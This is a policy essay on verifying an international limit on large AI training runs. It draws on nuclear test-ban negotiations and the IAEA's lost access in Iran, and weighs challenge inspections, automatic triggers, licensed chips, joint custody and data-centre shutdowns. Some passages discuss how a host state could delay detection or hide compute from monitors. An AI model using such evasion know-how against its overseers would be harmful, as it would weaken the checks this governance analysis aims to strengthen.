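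The wording of the rule can cause further delay. By day 23 the run has used only about 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the host can claim that it meant to stop below the limit. Requiring the host to declare any run that passes half the limit would remove this excuse, because an undeclared run would be in breach from about day 15.

Six days is also very little time for a response to work. Export controls would not affect chips that are already running. The other state could threaten to leave the agreement or start a large run itself, and hope that the host stops. Once the run is over, the host can copy the model, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, says that a regime that detects the run this late provides "information, not a warning".

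### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley writes that neither came from a technical expert. The inspections that would reduce the doubt could also be used for espionage.

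The difference between three and seven visits a year could have mattered, though perhaps less than it seemed. In a hypothetical year with 70 unexplained tremors, five of them secret tests, three visits would give inspectors a 20% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would give them 42%. This assumes that they choose at random and always recognise a test site. If better seismometers cut the number of unexplained tremors to 20, including the same five tests, three visits would give them a 60% chance. In this example, improving the instruments helps more than raising the quota from three to seven.

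The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could rely mainly on its own instruments. It left out underground tests, and both countries continued them for decades.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to explain how doubt came to be used for political ends. A test's seismic signal could be muffled, but nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Opponents of a complete test ban made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard the deception would be and what would happen to a government caught trying it. The science ruled out some claims on both sides, but it could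 not determine how much risk was acceptable.

Opponents of a compute agreement could use the same tactic. Daley therefore wants the two sides to test monitoring methods together before their positions harden, using agreed assumptions about what a cheat could do. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing ideas that negotiators later used in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.

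### What inspectors lost in Iran

Inspectors detected traces of uranium at undeclared sites in Iran. Western officials suspect the traces could be evidence of a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while Iran says its nuclear programme is entirely peaceful. The IAEA spent more than six years seeking a credible explanation.

Over the same period, the IAEA could see less of the rest of Iran's nuclear programme. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and test centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran also failed to respond to requests for access to the agency's monitoring equipment. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned in a statement quoted by Crisis Group that this was damaging the agency's "continuity of knowledge", meaning its unbroken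 record of what Iran had and where. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras.

Inspectors still visited Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025. On 12 June, the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. That day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors see it. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the visit never took place. A year later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

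The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation. In September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but they almost immediately disagreed about what it meant. Grossi said it covered all facilities, while Iran said it "does not create access", according to Dawn's *IAEA, Iran differ on ‘access’ under new agreement* (2025). Iran ended the agreement in November.

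By late February 2026 inspectors had visited nearly all the declared sites that the strikes had missed, but none of those that were hit. The agency could see in commercial satellite images that there was activity at some bombed sites, but could not confirm its purpose without going there. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. From then until mid-November, inspectors could visit only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

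The agency's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium, for 13 June 2025, included 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%, not far below the roughly 90% used in bombs. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 the agency still could not locate this material or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium.

Even if Iran reopened every site and inspectors weighed all the uranium they were shown, they would struggle to tell whether the bombing had destroyed any missing uranium or someone had taken it away. Grossi has said that Iran must explain whether the attacks changed its stocks and which places nobody can reach, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يحذر من «قلق خطير» بشأن منشآت إيران*. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb. About 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% contain that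 much, so an unexplained loss of 10% of the most enriched stock would be enough.

Centrifuges are a harder problem because inspectors have not seen the workshops since February 2021 and do not know how many machines Iran has made since then. Even if they counted every centrifuge Iran showed them, they would not know whether it had more.

An interruption in monitoring at a data centre would be worse in one respect, because monitors could recount the chips afterwards but could not measure what the chips had done in the meantime.

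**The decision by states.** The IAEA's Board is supposed to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, says the Board held off at five meetings between June 2025 and June 2026 to give Iran time to change course. The Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after finding it non-compliant. Murphy (2026) notes that this was the first such referral in 20 years. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

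The Security Council could impose sanctions, but Russia and China can veto them. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that the two countries voted against adopting the agenda at a later Council meeting on Iran. On 13 November the IAEA repeated that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that Grossi proposed a gradual return of inspectors. Iran says it does not have to accept full monitoring while it is under threat of attack.

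Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites is hard to interpret. A government hiding uranium would keep them out, but so might one that feared inspections would reveal to its attackers what had survived.

### When access also helps a rival

Iran has accused the IAEA of aiding the Israeli and American attacks. *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* (Massoud, 2025) reports that Grossi "vigorously" rejects this. Twice in 18 months, military action followed IAEA findings. That does not show that inspectors' information helped anyone choose targets, and both attackers had their own intelligence services. But other governments may still remember the sequence when inspectors request access.

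Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists whose work Daley summarises, use this kind of fear to explain why arms control is rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reassure one side and be safe for the other to give, and sometimes no such level exists.

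The problem is smaller for weapons that are easy to recognise from outside and separate from civilian life. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos with biotechnology. Satellites can photograph a silo, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks it may learn valuable secrets about the rest of the plant. AI data centres are in between, because large ones are easy to see but their chips have both civilian and military uses. Monitors checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a state can gather computing power and which sites do military work.

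Daley argues that better analysis could make this worse. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use could show a rival how often a company runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing is, especially when combined with satellite pictures and hiring records. The host must also worry about what future AI systems will be able to infer from stored data. It therefore releases less, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic critics of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage.

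The reply is that a narrow instrument can check compliance without revealing much else, as the neutron detectors did under the INF treaty. Daley partly accepts this, but he wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", meaning that they separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the host check what was collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of such other information in six limited tasks, but he considers it unproven that a whole verification regime could do the same against a hostile state.

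For example, a power meter that takes two readings a second produces 172,800 readings a day. If these stay in a sealed box on the site and only a daily yes or no leaves it, the rival's government receives one bit a day, provided the box is secure and the answer always comes at the same time.

Observation-only inspection seems to me better suited to routine monitoring than to investigating an alarm. After an alarm, investigators need job records, interviews and perhaps a visit, so a rival that wants to look around has a reason to hope for alarms. The mandate would need to specify in advance what monitors may see after each kind of alarm.

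### Why states rarely demand challenge inspections

According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states tend not to demand a challenge inspection when a great power protects the suspected violator. States probably also hold back because they may have to reveal how they learned of the suspected violation, the suspect may demand an inspection in return, and a visit that finds nothing would embarrass them and make their next demand harder.

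Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose automatic triggers for AI inspections. If monitoring data showed an agreed type of anomaly, inspectors would have the right to visit without any state having to make an accusation. This would also save the days governments might spend deciding whether to request a visit.

Not every alarm should trigger a visit, because hundreds of metered sites would produce frequent false alarms. Requiring alarms on two consecutive days would prevent nearly all needless visits if false alarms are random, and would use only one of the six spare days.

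Automatic triggers have two limits that better statistics cannot remove. They work only where monitors already have instruments or records, so a well-hidden data centre may never set one off. The host can also refuse to let inspectors in. That would probably look worse than refusing a government's request, because the host could not blame a hostile government for the inspection, but someone would still have to decide how to respond.

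### Adding control

Inspectors who can only observe still need the host's cooperation after a dispute begins. Some forms of control avoid this dependence by requiring the host to give up a choice in advance.

**Chips that block unapproved work.** *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can monitor all the data going in and out. This processor could just observe the chip's work and report on it, or it could also enforce rules, for instance by preventing a large training run from starting until several states had approved it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside and could also permanently disable the chip.

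*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a valid licence. Even a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out.

If these chips worked as intended, a forbidden run on them would never start, so nobody would have to complete an investigation within 29 days. But the renewal period matters. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a chip that must install an update every three months to keep working. If governments reached their decision on day 23 and all the chips were due for renewal on the same random day in a 90-day cycle, there would be only about a 7% chance that it fell within the remaining six days. Approval for each large run, or a licence lasting only a few days, would suit the 10^26 rule better.

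The main drawback is that a state would give its rival some power over its own computing. In a crisis, the rival could withhold approval for lawful work, and a flaw in the shared design could affect very many chips at once. The technology was also far from ready in 2025. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but expected early versions to compromise on security. O'Gara and colleagues listed resistance to tampering by states, privacy, cost and the time needed for large-scale production as open problems. Millions of existing chips would also need new hardware or replacement.

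**Joint custody** would require staff from both sides to agree before anyone could remove chips or start a large job. A dual-key lock like the one in the INF treaty would prevent the removal of stored chips, unless the host was willing to break in. Joint custody of a working data centre would be far more intrusive, because foreign staff would need to understand the jobs they were approving and either side could delay the other's work. No large AI cluster has a comparable arrangement to learn from.

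**Shutting down a data centre** is technically the simplest option, because operators already know how to switch off their machines. Under a power to suspend work after a serious alarm, the suspect run would stop while investigators found out what it was. An honest operator could then resume from a saved copy, losing time but little work.

Closing a site with 100,000 chips for a day would cost $4.8 million if an hour on one chip sells for two dollars, not counting the harm to hospitals or other customers that depend on the site. A power to shut down sites would therefore need a much lower false-alarm rate than a right to ask questions.

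It would also work only if the operator obeyed or the monitors controlled the switch. If a government refused, other states could respond only with sanctions or force. The attacks on Iran damaged enrichment plants that inspectors had no power to close, but they also ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium.
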